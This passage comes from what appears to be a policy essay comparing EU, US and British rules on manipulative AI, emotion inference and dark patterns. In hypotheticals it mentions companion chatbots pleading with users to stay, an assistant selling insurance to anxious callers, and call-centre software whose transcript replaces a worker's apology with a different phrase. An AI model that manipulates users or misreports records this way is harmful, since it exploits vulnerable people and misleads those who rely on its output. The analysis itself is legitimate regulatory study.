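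Both sides dislike the proposal's definition of a vulnerable consumer. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, distress, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure, and a test of gravity could exclude many people in those situations. A client who rings Co-op Legal Services days after her husband's death would probably pass the test, but a bank customer anxious about a fee probably would not, even though software had identified her anxiety and used it.

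CCIA Europe argues that the definition is too broad because companies would have to foresee addictions and financial distress, and could do so only by monitoring people more closely. Under Articles 12 and 13, traders need not process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which partly answers this objection. The objection is also weakest for companies that already score their customers' moods, since they can hardly claim that they had no way of knowing a customer was upset.

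### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

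In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that an injury may count as substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". That would cover the shop whose ten million customers lost up to €2 each. The FTC added that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It would therefore find it easier to act against a chatbot that costs millions of people a few cents than against a companion that makes a few thousand feel guilty and afraid. The AI Act is closer to the reverse, since it recognises psychological harm but requires the harm to be significant.

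The FTC has used its powers against dark patterns on a large scale. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Of this, $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each.

Also in September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to provide information about companion chatbots and their effects on children and teenagers. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The inquiry is a study and need not lead to any penalty, but the FTC can demand internal documents, so it could find out whether a company tested which farewell replies keep users talking.

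States have passed more specific laws. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, requires break reminders for users known to be minors and lets people injured by a violation sue. Legislators removed a provision in an early draft that would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use. Neither state's law stops a companion from pleading with Tom to stay after reminding him that it is software. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots goes further on advertising by barring them from using what someone says in a conversation to decide which products to promote.

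Workers' protections also depend on the state. New York employers must tell new staff in writing if they monitor their calls, emails or internet use. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to disclose when they use AI in decisions such as promotion or discipline, and has forbidden uses that discriminate. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, state that systems analysing tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate on grounds such as race or disability. None of these rules prevents an employer from inferring workers' emotions. An American call centre can score Grace's tone if it gives any notice the state requires, but it takes a legal risk if her accent lowers the score.

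### Britain

Britain has relied on existing regulators since a 2023 government white paper on AI, and each applies its own law. For shops and apps, the main regulator is the Competition and Markets Authority. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide without going to court whether a company has broken consumer law, and to fine the company up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under British law, as under the EU's directive, the test is whether a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision, with no threshold of serious harm. People can also count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, without the test of gravity in the EU's proposal.

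Financial firms face a stricter standard. Since 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank whose assistant sold insurance to anxious callers would have to show that the policies suited them, even if everything the assistant said was true. The regulator would not have to decide whether the technique was manipulative, which avoids most of the difficulty in Article 5. However, protection varies by sector, and a retailer using the same assistant to sell mattresses would have no such duty.

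British workers have no equivalent of the EU's emotion ban. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in 2022 that it had yet to see any emotion AI that met the law's requirements, but it did not prohibit the technology. It has acted against intrusive biometric monitoring, ordering Serco Leisure in 2024 to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The surveys of British call centres suggest that many employers use sentiment analysis anyway.

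Grace would therefore have to build her own case. If the software marks down people of her national origin more than others, her employer could be liable for indirect discrimination unless it could justify the practice. But she would need other agents' scores to prove the pattern. She could more easily request her own transcripts under her right of access to personal data, and there she would find "I'm so sure about this" in place of her apology.
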